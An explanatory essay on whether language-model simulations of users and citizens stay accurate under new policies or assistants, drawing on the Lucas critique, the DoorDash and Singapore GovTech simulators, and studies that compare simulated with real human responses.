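# Do language-model simulations of people break down when conditions change?

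## How language models are made to stand in for people

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. Much of that text records what people say and do, so researchers, companies and governments now use these models to play the part of people. A simulated user is a model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. A synthetic population is a set of simulated people meant to match the make-up and answers of a real population. Both are cheap and fast, and their buyers mostly want them for situations that have not happened yet, such as the release of a new assistant or the introduction of a proposed tax. They may be least dependable in those situations. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships fitted to past behaviour can fail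 when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

The delivery company DoorDash uses a chatbot to handle customers' complaints. Its engineers used to test each change on a small share of real customers, often 1 percent, and read the transcripts by hand. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how they now test changes on simulated customers. A language model reads the transcript of a past complaint and extracts a description of the customer and the problem. A simulator then plays that customer in a conversation with the version of the chatbot under test, choosing at each turn to supply details, push back, carry on or ask for a human. A mock server supplies the order data, so no real refund is issued, and another model grades the conversation. In the sample case, the customer is "polite,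 detail-oriented, frustrated" and is missing three cookies and some pulled pork. The chatbot offers $55 in credits, a $55 refund, or a redelivery with $10 in credits. The simulated customer asks about timing and takes the refund. The grader passes the chatbot for identifying the problem but fails it on company policy and repetition.

Developers also train assistants by having them converse with simulated users. The ratings, replies or choices that a simulated user produces for such purposes are called simulated feedback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects the resulting assistant.

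Suppose a finance ministry is considering a carbon tax on petrol and wants to know whether people would drive less or absorb the cost. The question comes from *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), a proposal for simulating reactions to policy. The ministry could create a few thousand simulated citizens in the proportions of the census, tell each one about the tax and count the answers. Parts of this already exist. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) describes Pollitics, a virtual polling platform that builds its population from official demographic statistics. A language model produces the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "don't know" for each member, and the platform draws a vote from them.

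*Before It Goes Public*, by Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes Echo, an app in which simulated Singaporeans react to draft announcements. One sample announcement was a Budget item providing $2 billion to co-fund pay rises for lower-wage workers over three years. A simulated small-business owner objected to cost and regulation, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would change structurally once the money ran out. The agency tells officials to treat such replies as "hypotheses, not conclusions". Vendors are more ambitious. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Ben Warner, once Boris Johnson's chief data adviser and now co-founder of a company that sells synthetic audiences, explains why a Treasury might want one. He says its officials "don't get to test their policy-making because they affect markets".

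### From predicting text to playing a part

Both cases start from a model trained for another purpose. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model stretches of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that came next. Formally, the model is a conditional distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token, a word or part of a word. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, illustrate this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is more likely than "bananas". If "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" becomes the more likely word. Prompting a model to be a retired teacher from Ohio also changes which words are likely to come next, but with a longer piece of preceding text.

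Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model has to simulate people to predict text well. For example, to continue a quarrel on a web forum, it has to simulate the participants, including their goals and ways of writing. On their account, a base model, which is the model produced by pretraining, can play a vast range of characters. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, add that the training text is full of people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise. It also includes much of published social science, which has a drawback as well as benefits. A model that reproduces a famous experiment may be repeating the published result, which would be little evidence that it can predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

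Developers then apply instruction tuning, in which they train the base model further on requests paired with good replies and reward the replies that human raters prefer. Marks and colleagues, who use the wider term post-training, think this refines a single character, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, most simulated people are the Assistant imitating someone.

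The Assistant is an odd choice for simulating people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers optimise it for exhaustive, orderly, error-free replies, while real users make a partial effort, reveal their purpose gradually and leave when they have had enough. In DoorDash's sample, the source complaint contains the phrase "under review idk why", but the simulated customer asks about refund times in complete sentences and thanks the chatbot three times. A simulated taxpayer with the same tendencies would read the whole leaflet and be receptive to the government's argument.

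Using a base model instead avoids some of these problems but creates others. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that argues for simulating research subjects with language models, notes that a base model shown the start of a questionnaire may continue writing the questionnaire instead of answering it. Developers of leading models also mostly keep their base versions private.

### Four ways to build a simulated person

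The simplest tool is a persona prompt, a text description of a person whom the model is told to answer as. It can be a single line, such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian", which Horton and colleagues use. Argyle and colleagues wrote a first-person prompt for each participant in a real survey. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican", then lists race, sex, income and age, and stops where the person would answer so that the model fills in the answer.

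They call the method silicon sampling, and its logic fits in one line. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, so a model's own P(B) is wrong. Argyle and colleagues replace it by drawing backstories from a nationally representative election survey. This corrects the mix of people, but the model still supplies the other factor, how people with a given backstory vote, and that has to be right already. The formula also omits conditions, meaning everything people respond to in a setting, such as the rules, prices, message, date, or assistant they talk to. If C stands for these conditions, the ministry needs P(V | B, C) at a value of C that its citizens have never lived under.

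Persona prompts can produce inaccurate simulations even under familiar conditions. Anthis and colleagues warn that a line such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" carries more than its literal meaning. It may lead the model to draw on text about ethnicity, or lead a sycophantic model to produce a stereotype. They suggest using richer descriptions, or dropping the role-play and asking the model to predict, as an expert, what such people would do.

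Retrieval reduces how much the model has to guess by giving it records of real human behaviour, such as past answers, chat logs or focus-group remarks. A search program picks out the records most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Other builders attach the records to a persona in advance. Echo's personas are based on focus-group transcripts. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios at DoorDash that each include one past customer's traits, story and desired outcome, such as a full refund. Retrieval can also add recent news, which helps when the model's training data is out of date, but the stored records still show how people behaved under the old conditions.

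Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on human responses. Naous and colleagues took 384,336 conversations between real people and ChatGPT and trained a model to produce the human's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with K human messages gives K + 1 training examples, one for each message and a last one that teaches the model to end the conversation. Each example includes a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, so that an experimenter can later give the simulated user a chosen task. They started from Llama base models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, reasoning that a base model has less assistant behavior to unlearn. Other groups fine-tune on survey answers or on the choices people made in laboratory experiments.

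The last approach bases each simulated person on one real person by putting that individual's own words or earlier answers into the prompt. Some researchers use the transcript of a one- to two-hour interview. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, build each synthetic respondent from the recorded attributes of one European Social Survey participant and hold back that participant's other answers for comparison. People who build simulations combine all these approaches freely.

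### Average, spread, individual and change

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the behaviour of the people it simulates, on a stated measure and under stated conditions. The measure and conditions matter because a simulation can match people in one respect and fail in another. Argyle and colleagues, for example, say that their notion of fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

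A little notation, adapted from Suchecki and Florès, helps here. Write a person's answer as

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the person's profile, f(xᵢ) is the typical answer among people with that profile, and eᵢ is whatever makes this one differ. Two retired teachers of the same age, town and party share an f and can still disagree about petrol. A simulator that returns f(xᵢ) every time gets the average of every group exactly right. It also makes the population too uniform and misses each individual by eᵢ. Adding random noise would restore the spread without bringing any individual closer. Nor does knowing the spread guarantee producing it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is about this gap: a model might state correctly that 70 people in 100 would choose A, which is a different feat from choosing A about 70 times when asked 100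 times to answer as one of them.

A simulation can get the average, the spread and individuals right under one set of conditions without showing what would happen under another. The ministry needs to know the difference between two conditions. In an experiment, this is the treatment effect, which is how much an intervention changes an outcome compared with a control condition. The invented numbers below give the average weekly distance driven per person, assuming only the tax changes.

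| | Before the tax | After the tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drivers | 100 km | 95 km | −5 km |
| Simulation A | 100 km | 80 km | −20 km |
| Simulation B | 110 km | 105 km | −5 km |

Simulation A perfectly matches a driving survey taken before the tax, so anyone checking the two simulations against that survey would pick A. But A overstates the fall in driving fourfold. If revenue is proportional to distance driven, a ministry relying on A would budget for about 16 percent less than it will collect. Simulation B never gets the level of driving right, but it would have served the ministry better. A model might produce results like A's if it learned how far people drive from text about commuting, but learned how they react to higher petrol prices from people announcing online that they would give up the car.

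### Hopes, challenges and kinds of change

Anthis and colleagues hope that simulated people will provide inexpensive research, samples without the gaps left by people who don't answer surveys, data for training AI systems, and trials of large policies that no one could run on a real population. For now, they recommend using simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. In their review, which covers work up to May 2025, they identify five challenges to overcome before the larger hopes can be met.

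The first challenge, which they call diversity, is that models give generic answers where people vary. They use "bias" to mean systematic error about particular groups, so a model that assumes half of all chief executives are women is biased as a simulator. Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user rather than be accurate, which they trace directly to instruction tuning. Alienness means producing humanlike answers through processes unlike a human's, which makes it hard to know when the answers will stop resembling people's. Generalization is staying accurate outside the settings, populations and measures already studied. They treat it as the challenge that connects the others. They suggest that even sycophancy fits, since a simulator is an assistant used for something other than what it was trained to do.

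The general term for such a mismatch is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases people use it on. Conditions can shift in at least five ways, and a simulator that works under one kind of shift may not work under another.

A new treatment seems the mildest change: the same kind of people encounter a message, price or offer that the model has no record of anyone encountering. A later date brings in events after the training cutoff, when the model's training data ends, and opinions may have changed since then. A new population means asking the same question of different people, as when someone asks a model trained mostly on American text to answer for Singaporeans.

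DoorDash's situation involves a new assistant. The logged assistant is the one whose conversations a simulator learned from. In the data of Naous and colleagues, that is ChatGPT, so a person's third message is partly a reply to ChatGPT's second. An assistant that asked more questions or made more mistakes would draw out messages that are rare in those logs.

A new policy can involve several of these shifts at once, and people have time to adapt to the rules and to one another. Some simulations try to include this adaptation. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates workers with written biographies who change how much they work in response to a tax schedule, and a simulated planner who revises the schedule only after the workers have had a "tax year" to adjust. How each worker adjusts still depends on the underlying language model. Anthis and colleagues place large policy experiments among the hardest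 uses of simulation, and they offer only a partial check, which is to test the simulation's smaller components on real people where possible.

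## The Lucas critique and what it implies for simulated people

By the early 1970s, economists had large statistical models of national economies that forecast the next few quarters well. They also used these models to compare the long-term effects of different policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that success at short-term forecasting gives no reason to trust those comparisons.

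The immediate dispute was over whether a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. The models implied that it could, because in past data unemployment tended to be lower when prices were rising faster. Lucas shows how such a relationship could appear in the data and still be useless to a government. In his example, producers see the price of what they sell before they know how prices in general have changed. If all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand and makes more. As long as average inflation stays steady, the data will show output rising with prices. But if the government raises inflation permanently, producers come to expect it and stop mistaking it for demand, so output is no higher than it would otherwise have been.

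The models Lucas criticised had the general form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x covers policy and other outside influences, ε is chance, and θ is the set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they tried different values of x and left θ alone. This works only if θ is invariant, meaning that it stays the same when conditions change. (Economists also call such a relationship structural.) Lucas argues that θ usually isn't invariant, because it summarises people's decisions, and people decide partly on the basis of what they expect. He reduces the essay to a syllogism. The equations of a model consist of people's best decision rules, and the best rule depends on the circumstances people are planning for, so a change in policy changes the equations. He claims little originality for this, crediting Frank Knight, John Muth and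 Milton Friedman with the substance and noting that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated the objection.

The models' good forecasts don't refute Lucas's argument, because they depended on frequent corrections. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often, and when recent predictions had run too high, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. This helps predict the next quarter, but it doesn't show what would happen over ten years under a different policy rule. A developer who updates a simulated user with last month's conversations could get similarly good short-term predictions, but they would be just as weak a guide to how people would respond to a very different assistant.

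### A tax cut and a rebate

In this invented example, a household has 20 years ahead of it, earns no interest on savings, and likes to spend evenly. The government permanently cuts its taxes by $1,000 a year. The household gains $20,000 in all, or $1,000 a year, so it spends each year's cut in full. An economist who has seen many such cuts fits a rule that a dollar of extra income raises spending by a dollar. Then the government sends out a one-off rebate of $1,000. The household spreads it over 20 years, spending $50 a year. The fitted rule predicts that it will spend $1,000 in the first year, which is 20 times the actual amount.

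The household followed the same principle both times:

extra spending per year = total extra income expected ÷ 20

This relationship is invariant. The economist's rule is the special case in which the extra income never stops. If the household instead thinks the next government will reverse the "permanent" cut after four years, it expects $4,000 in all and spends only $200 a year. The tax schedule is the same whether or not the household expects a reversal, so an economist can't predict the response from the schedule alone.

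Lucas works through a case from business investment, where the error goes the other way. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits for buying equipment affect investment, treating each credit as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent, Lucas calculates that a credit firms expect to be brief can have about seven times the effect of one they expect to last. The ratio is about 4.5 under a more realistic pattern, in which the credit is off for five years on average and on for one. He thinks the true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the calculation lets firms adjust fully within a year. A forecaster who treats every measure as permanent therefore overstates the response to the rebate and understates the response to the credit, so no single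 correction factor would fix both errors.

Lucas's remedy is to estimate how θ depends on the policy rule, which he thinks economists could do for rules that the public understands. If a government acts by surprise, nobody can know what people will come to expect, so nobody can predict how they will behave. He concludes that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

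### Users who stop checking

The same thing can happen with AI assistants. In this example, also with invented numbers, checking an answer costs a user $1 of time and catches every error, while an unnoticed error costs $10. If the assistant errs with probability p, an unchecked answer costs 10p dollars on average, so a user who knows p will check when the error rate is above 10 percent. A simulator learns from the logs of an assistant that errs 20 percent of the time, and every user in those logs checks.

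| Assistant's error rate | What real users do | Unnoticed errors, real users | Unnoticed errors, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (logged assistant) | Check | 0% of answers | 0% |
| 11% | Check | 0% | 0% |
| 9% | Stop checking | 9% | 0% |
| 5% (new assistant) | Stop checking | 5% | 0% |

When the developer replaces the old assistant with one that errs 5 percent of the time, real users stop checking, and unnoticed errors rise from none to 5 percent of answers. The simulated users keep checking, so the developer's test shows no unnoticed errors. The test also misses the new assistant's benefit, because real users' average cost falls from $1 per answer to 50 cents while the simulated users still pay $1. If the user bears the whole cost of an error, everyone is better off. If someone else, such as a patient, bears some of it, the developer may have made things worse without finding out.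 A smaller improvement can produce more unnoticed errors. Cutting the error rate from 11 to 9 percent raises them from none to 9 percent of answers.

The simulator learned that users check answers, but the relationship that stays the same when the assistant changes is that they check when it is worth the effort. A simulator can't tell these two patterns apart from the logs of an assistant with one constant error rate, though it might with more varied logs. If the old assistant had erred on 2 percent of spelling questions and 30 percent of tax questions, and users had checked only the tax answers, a simulator could have learned that checking depends on the error rate.

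Real users also need time to discover that an assistant has improved. Many would keep checking for a while, so the simulator could look accurate in a comparison made in the first week. Lucas considers and rejects a similar hope, that people's behaviour will shift slowly enough for old models to remain usable in the short run. Some changes have immediate effects. For example, an income-tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary raises the share of disposable income that people spend. Slow effects still belong in the assessment of the policy.

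### How much it has mattered in economics

Lucas's deduction does not establish how far θ moves in practice. Several economists have looked for evidence that it moves and found little. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, built a database of every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and found virtually no evidence in them that supported the critique. Their own test, on the demand for money in Britain, produced evidence against it.

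Estimates suggest that American policymakers changed how they set interest rates over several decades. The Lucas critique predicts that such changes should cause breaks in equations fitted to past data, yet statistical tests often found none. Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argues that the two findings are compatible because the policy changes were modest and the equations were not very sensitive to changes of that size. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, think that the tests also missed real breaks. In their simulations, a shift in policy changes both the equations' coefficients and the size of the economy's random disturbances, and the standard tests are bad at detecting the change in coefficients when the disturbances change too. Once they allow for this, they find evidence in favour of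 the critique.

I find Rudebusch's explanation the most useful one here, because it suggests when an old relationship will hold.

A simulator might remain usable after a minor update to an assistant, just as the old equations remained usable after a modest change in interest-rate policy. But even if the simulator passes many tests on minor updates, a developer learns little about how it will perform after a major one.

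Many economists responded to Lucas by building models of individuals who look ahead and choose as well as they can, hoping that preferences would be more stable than the patterns they produce. This didn't always help. Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, reported in 1999 that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better. Hurtado, of the Bank of Spain, finds that a standard model of this kind, estimated as the data arrived in the 1970s, would have behaved much like an old Phillips curve (the fitted link between inflation and unemployment), with marked shifts in its parameters. Sergi, who has studied how economists read Lucas, describes a lasting disagreement over whether modelling individual choice guarantees stable parameters or only evidence can show that they are stable. Researchers now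 disagree about language models in the same way.

### Simulated people who can reason about the change

Horton, Filippas and Manning argue that agents based on language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique than agents in older simulations, which follow rules a programmer wrote in advance even when conditions change. Agents based on language models can reason about a new environment, though Horton and colleagues claim only that this mitigates the problem. In the checking example, a developer could tell the simulated user that the new assistant errs once in 20 answers, and the model could work out that checking is no longer worth the effort.

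Their minimum-wage simulation shows the kind of adaptation they mean. It is modelled on a field experiment by Horton, in which employers in an online labour market faced randomly assigned minimum wages. They hired almost as often as before but shifted substantially towards more productive workers. In the simulation, a language model has to hire one of two dishwashers. One has no experience and asks for $13 an hour, and the other has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17. In half of the cases, a $15 minimum raises any lower request to $15. In results published in February 2026, Horton and colleagues ran the scenarios five times on each of 43 models. They did this both without any information about normal pay and with a statement that the typical wage was $12.

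| Effect of the minimum wage | No typical wage stated | Typical wage of $12 stated |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay of the person hired | +$1.31 | +$1.98 |
| Experience of the person hired | +0.08 years | +0.27 years |

The rise in pay is weak evidence of adaptation, since the model had to hire someone. An employer who always chose the experienced applicant would pay $1 more on average under the minimum, and one who always chose the novice would pay $2 more, though neither had changed whom they hired. The experience of the workers hired is more informative. Since applicants have either one year of experience or none, the share of simulated employers choosing the experienced worker rose by 8 percentage points in one version and 27 in the other. This agrees in direction with the field experiment, but it also follows from simple arithmetic, because an experienced worker who asked for $15 used to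 cost $2 more than the novice and costs the same under the minimum. Because hiring was compulsory, the simulation couldn't test whether employers would hire fewer people, which is probably what a government would ask first.

Adding one sentence about typical pay to the prompt more than tripled the effect on experience. Horton and colleagues suggest that a model which isn't told the typical wage may infer one from the applicants' requests. The minimum wage raises those requests, so it may also raise the inferred wage, in which case the experiment changes two things at once. They add that human employers might well make the same inference. That is a fair defence of the simulation as an experiment, but it leaves a problem for policy. A real minimum wage can change what employers regard as normal pay, and someone has to decide what typical wage to put in the prompt, because the simulation can't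 supply that number by itself.

*LLM Economist* also claims to mitigate the Lucas critique. Its simulated workers periodically vote on which planner should set taxes, so the rules change along with the economy. This gives the workers more changes to adapt to, but it doesn't show that they adapt as people would.

### Is a reasoned response a human one?

Lucas's theory assumes that people make the best decisions available to them, so a simulated user who calculates perfectly would fit the theory but could still be a poor guide to real users. Suppose that half of the users in the checking example keep checking out of habit after the new assistant arrives. Unnoticed errors then make up 2.5 percent of answers. A simulator that copies the old logs predicts none, and one whose simulated users calculate perfectly predicts 5 percent, so each is off by 2.5 percentage points.

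Horton and colleagues report a case in which better calculation made models less like people. Their experiment extends one by Ryan Oprea, who showed participants 100 closed boxes, some containing money. In one condition participants would receive the contents of a random box, and in the other the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk. The second offer is worth exactly the average, but participants misjudged it in much the same way as the gamble, valuing it too highly when few boxes contained money and too little when most did. When Horton and colleagues gave similar choices to language models, the weaker ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3, made pronounced errors of this kind. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek more often gave the exact average. These three models produced the human pattern most clearly when the prompt described them as "very bad at math".

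All five models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the direction of the result is more worrying than its size. If this trend continues, stronger models will need more instruction to make ordinary human mistakes. A prompt can supply that instruction, but the experimenter then has to know how bad at maths the population is and whether a new policy will make people more careful. Horton and colleagues have evidence that well-chosen instructions can help. They gave agents explicit social preferences matched to people's choices in one set of games, and the agents also behaved more like people in related games.

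*Bias Cascade* (2026) separates the steps at which a simulation can go wrong, using a scheme from sociology known as Coleman's boat. A change in institutions or information first alters people's circumstances, beliefs and goals. People then choose how to act, and their actions combine, with feedback, into a result for society. The paper assumes that models can identify people's beliefs and goals in a given situation about as well as humans can. Even on that assumption, a simulation can fail at the later steps. A model might correctly predict that drivers will resent a fuel tax but misestimate how many will leave the car at home and how that will affect the buses. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation*, raise the related objection that an agent can play its role plausibly without behaving as people do.

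So reasoning can help a simulator detect that a change matters and often predict which way people will respond. But it doesn't determine how strongly they will respond, because that depends on their habits, attention and mistakes, which the model must have learned.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

The 2026 position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that simulations can predict well, since GPT-4's predictions correlate strongly with human treatment effects across hundreds of comparisons, including some from after the model's training cutoff. But it argues that to replace human subjects, a simulation must also identify the process that produces the outcome. Matching the observed outcome can't establish this, according to the paper, because at least three mechanisms could produce the same result.

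Suppose simulated and real drivers both cut their driving by 5 percent after a carbon tax. The model may have reproduced accounts of earlier fuel taxes from its training data. It may have followed cues in the prompt, which described a cost-conscious commuter, announced a tax and asked about driving. Or the result may have come from interaction among the agents, for instance if some gave up their cars after hearing that their neighbours had. All three mechanisms could give 5 percent for this tax but different figures for the next one. Under the paper's standard, researchers may still use simulations for forecasts and hypotheses, but simulations count as evidence about people only when researchers state the assumptions that link the simulation to the human process and then try to disprove them.

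There is some evidence that recall and compliance are common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 42 studies of simulated societies, found that models could identify the experiment they were in 47.6 percent of the time, and that 65.3 percent of the prompts controlled the agents too tightly. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* tested agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Minor changes to persona format and instruction framing moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. People are sensitive to wording too, but a forecast that changed this much with minor edits to the prompt would be of little use to a ministry.

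Recall doesn't fully explain the models' answers, however. Horton and colleagues found that models without personas chose quite differently from people in a well-known set of experiments on sharing money, even though the published results were almost certainly in their training data.

Researchers who see the same results can also disagree about which mechanism produced them. In one study, pairs of language models played a "naming game", in which two players try to choose the same name, and the population settled on shared conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models recognised the coordination game and reproduced conventions they had met in training. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original study, accept in their reply that training data can contaminate such experiments,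 but deny that this rules out studying dynamics that really do emerge among the models.

Intervening in a simulation can help show what causes its results, which matching its output to observed data can't do. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes changing the supposed cause inside the simulation, measuring the effect, and repeating the test with other models and wordings. If neighbours' example is supposed to explain the fall in driving, the researcher can stop the agents from communicating and see whether the fall disappears. This shows how the simulation works, but not whether people work the same way, and convincing agent behaviour doesn't show that either. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticizes the many projects that treat believable agents as a reason to trust simulations of unknown situations. It cites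 a review in which 22 of 35 papers used believability as their main test.

### Filling gaps between known cases

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes the models more modestly, as powerful pattern matchers that interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between cases resembling those in their training data. They can do this well for widely discussed behaviour. But a model told to answer as a Midwestern farmer produces what such a person might say, based on the text it has seen, rather than the answer of a farmer drawn from a population.

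Part of Madden's case rests on a test of coherence. Suppose a forecaster has heard the answers Z₁ to Zₙ from n people, and the order of the people doesn't matter. The forecast for the next person should then equal the forecast for someone further down the line:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Madden cites experiments published in 2024 by Falck and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B broke this rule. The models' predictions drifted as they generated more data and added it to the prompt, and models with more instruction tuning generally did worse. These models are old, and generating each simulated person separately is a simple remedy. Madden argues more broadly that a model can produce varied answers without representing the population consistently, let alone updating that representation sensibly when a policy changes.

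Fine-tuning on human data may not solve the problem either. It can make a model very accurate on the tasks in the data, but Madden warns that the model may learn only to imitate those data and fail badly in a novel scenario. Researchers should therefore state which cases a simulator is meant for, and compare its answers with people's answers under a plan fixed in advance.

It is hard to say where that range ends. A new carbon tax may be less unfamiliar to a model than it seems, since the training text includes decades of arguments about fuel taxes, oil shocks and bus fares. Horton and colleagues also advise trusting simulations more on topics that are well covered in text, and they concede that accuracy in a new setting can't be guaranteed without a correct causal model. Their position is closer to Madden's than their slogans suggest, and they differ mainly in how far they expect the useful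 range to extend.

In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas studied a version of this question with a known answer. They generated data from a standard mathematical model of an economy, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to forecast it, and tested the network under policy settings it hadn't seen. It usually got the initial direction of a shock's effect right and the size roughly right, but its later predictions swung up and down too much, sometimes changing sign. A simple linear model had about ten times the mean squared error, or about three times the typical error. Gupta and Imas later acknowledged that this comparison favoured the transformer, because it had received the economy's parameters and shocks. In a follow-up without those advantages, it still beat a standard statistical filter. They conclude that the new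 methods weaken the Lucas critique for nearby changes in policy, but that it "does still bind". Their network learned from numbers and never simulated a person, so the result bears on whether such a system can carry patterns from one policy to another at all.

Horton and colleagues discuss a less encouraging case, a language model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides in New York. It predicted routes between intersections accurately, but the street map implied by its predictions had missing and invented streets, and it became much less accurate when the researchers introduced detours. A detour is a change in conditions, and this failure couldn't be foreseen from the model's accuracy on ordinary routes. Horton and colleagues reply that a model with clear driving instructions and regular updates about its surroundings wouldn't need a complete map. That is reasonable for driving,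 but for a proposed policy, the updates would have to include how people are reacting to it, which is what the ministry wanted to find out.

### What data could check

These positions lead to different predictions, which can be tested by counterfactual validation. This means running a simulator under a condition left out of its training and comparing the results with the behavior of people observed under that condition. In the checking example, a developer would build simulated users from the logs of the assistant that errs 20 percent of the time, then randomly assign real people to either that assistant or the one that errs 5 percent of the time. The developer would then compare the change in how often real people check with the change among simulated users.

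If Horton and colleagues are right about reasoning, simulated users who learn of the lower error rate should reduce their checking roughly as much as real users do, even though nobody in the logs ever stopped checking. Madden's account predicts that accuracy will fall as the new condition moves away from documented cases. For example, responses to a familiar fuel tax would be easier to simulate accurately than responses to a personal carbon allowance, even if both prompts explained the rules equally well. A researcher could test this by ranking the conditions by familiarity before seeing any human results.

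The position paper's argument implies that simulators that have predicted behavior equally well so far may give different predictions once someone intervenes. Disguising a famous experiment should make a simulator that relies on recall less accurate, and rewording the prompt without changing anyone's incentives should alter the predictions of one that relies on compliance with the prompt. If the predicted response stays the same after both changes and still matches how people behave, recall and compliance become less likely explanations for the simulator's accuracy.

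The economists who found little evidence for the Lucas critique would expect an old simulator to do well when the change is small. Every test can therefore compare the simulator with a forecast that people will carry on as before. A simulator that can't beat this forecast has added nothing. The developer should also measure real users more than once, perhaps in the first week and again after three months, because people who have just started using the new assistant may still be checking from habit.

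## Survey experiments and games: predicting responses to untried treatments

In a survey experiment, researchers divide participants at random, show each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. These experiments suit simulators well because the treatment is already text, the human result is on record, and the population, date and questions stay the same while the message changes. A simulator that fails under these conditions is unlikely to predict how people would respond to a real policy such as a carbon tax.

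### Seventy experiments and GPT-4

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 of these experiments for a study that Nature published in July 2026. All 70 used nationally representative American samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance. Together the experiments had 119,330 participants and produced 469 treatment effects. The team gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a description of a hypothetical participant, the material one group had read and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They did this for a representative sample under each condition and then calculated

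simulated effect = average simulated answer with the treatment − average simulated answer without it

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Many of the studies were published after its training cutoff. The correlation stayed high for those that nobody had published or posted by then, so memory of the results can't explain it. Prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also did well.

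This is strong evidence that a simulator can predict responses to a message it has never seen, but it doesn't show how new the message can be before its predictions fail. An unpublished experiment on hostility between Democrats and Republicans resembles dozens of published ones, so GPT-4 may have been interpolating between known cases, as we would expect from Madden's account.

The ability is also fairly recent. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effect sizes. GPT-4's forecasts reached 0.89, but those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, reached only 0.07. This is only one experiment, but such a large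 gap between successive generations is a reason for caution about assuming that failures found only in old models persist in newer ones.

### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects would be. It systematically overestimated them, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who wrote about the study for The Conversation.

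A correlation doesn't register this kind of error. If

simulated effect = a + b × real effect

then the correlation is exactly 1 for any positive b. In this example, with invented numbers, a ministry tests three letters that encourage people to leave the car at home, and b is 2.

| | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A | +1 point | +2 points |
| Letter B | +2 points | +4 points |
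| Letter C | +4 points | +8 points |

If all the letters cost the same, the simulation leads the ministry to the right choice, C. But suppose each percentage point is worth £1 million and C costs £3 million more than B. The simulation predicts that C will bring 4 more points than B, which would make it worth sending. In reality C brings only 2 more, so the ministry loses £1 million by choosing it over B.

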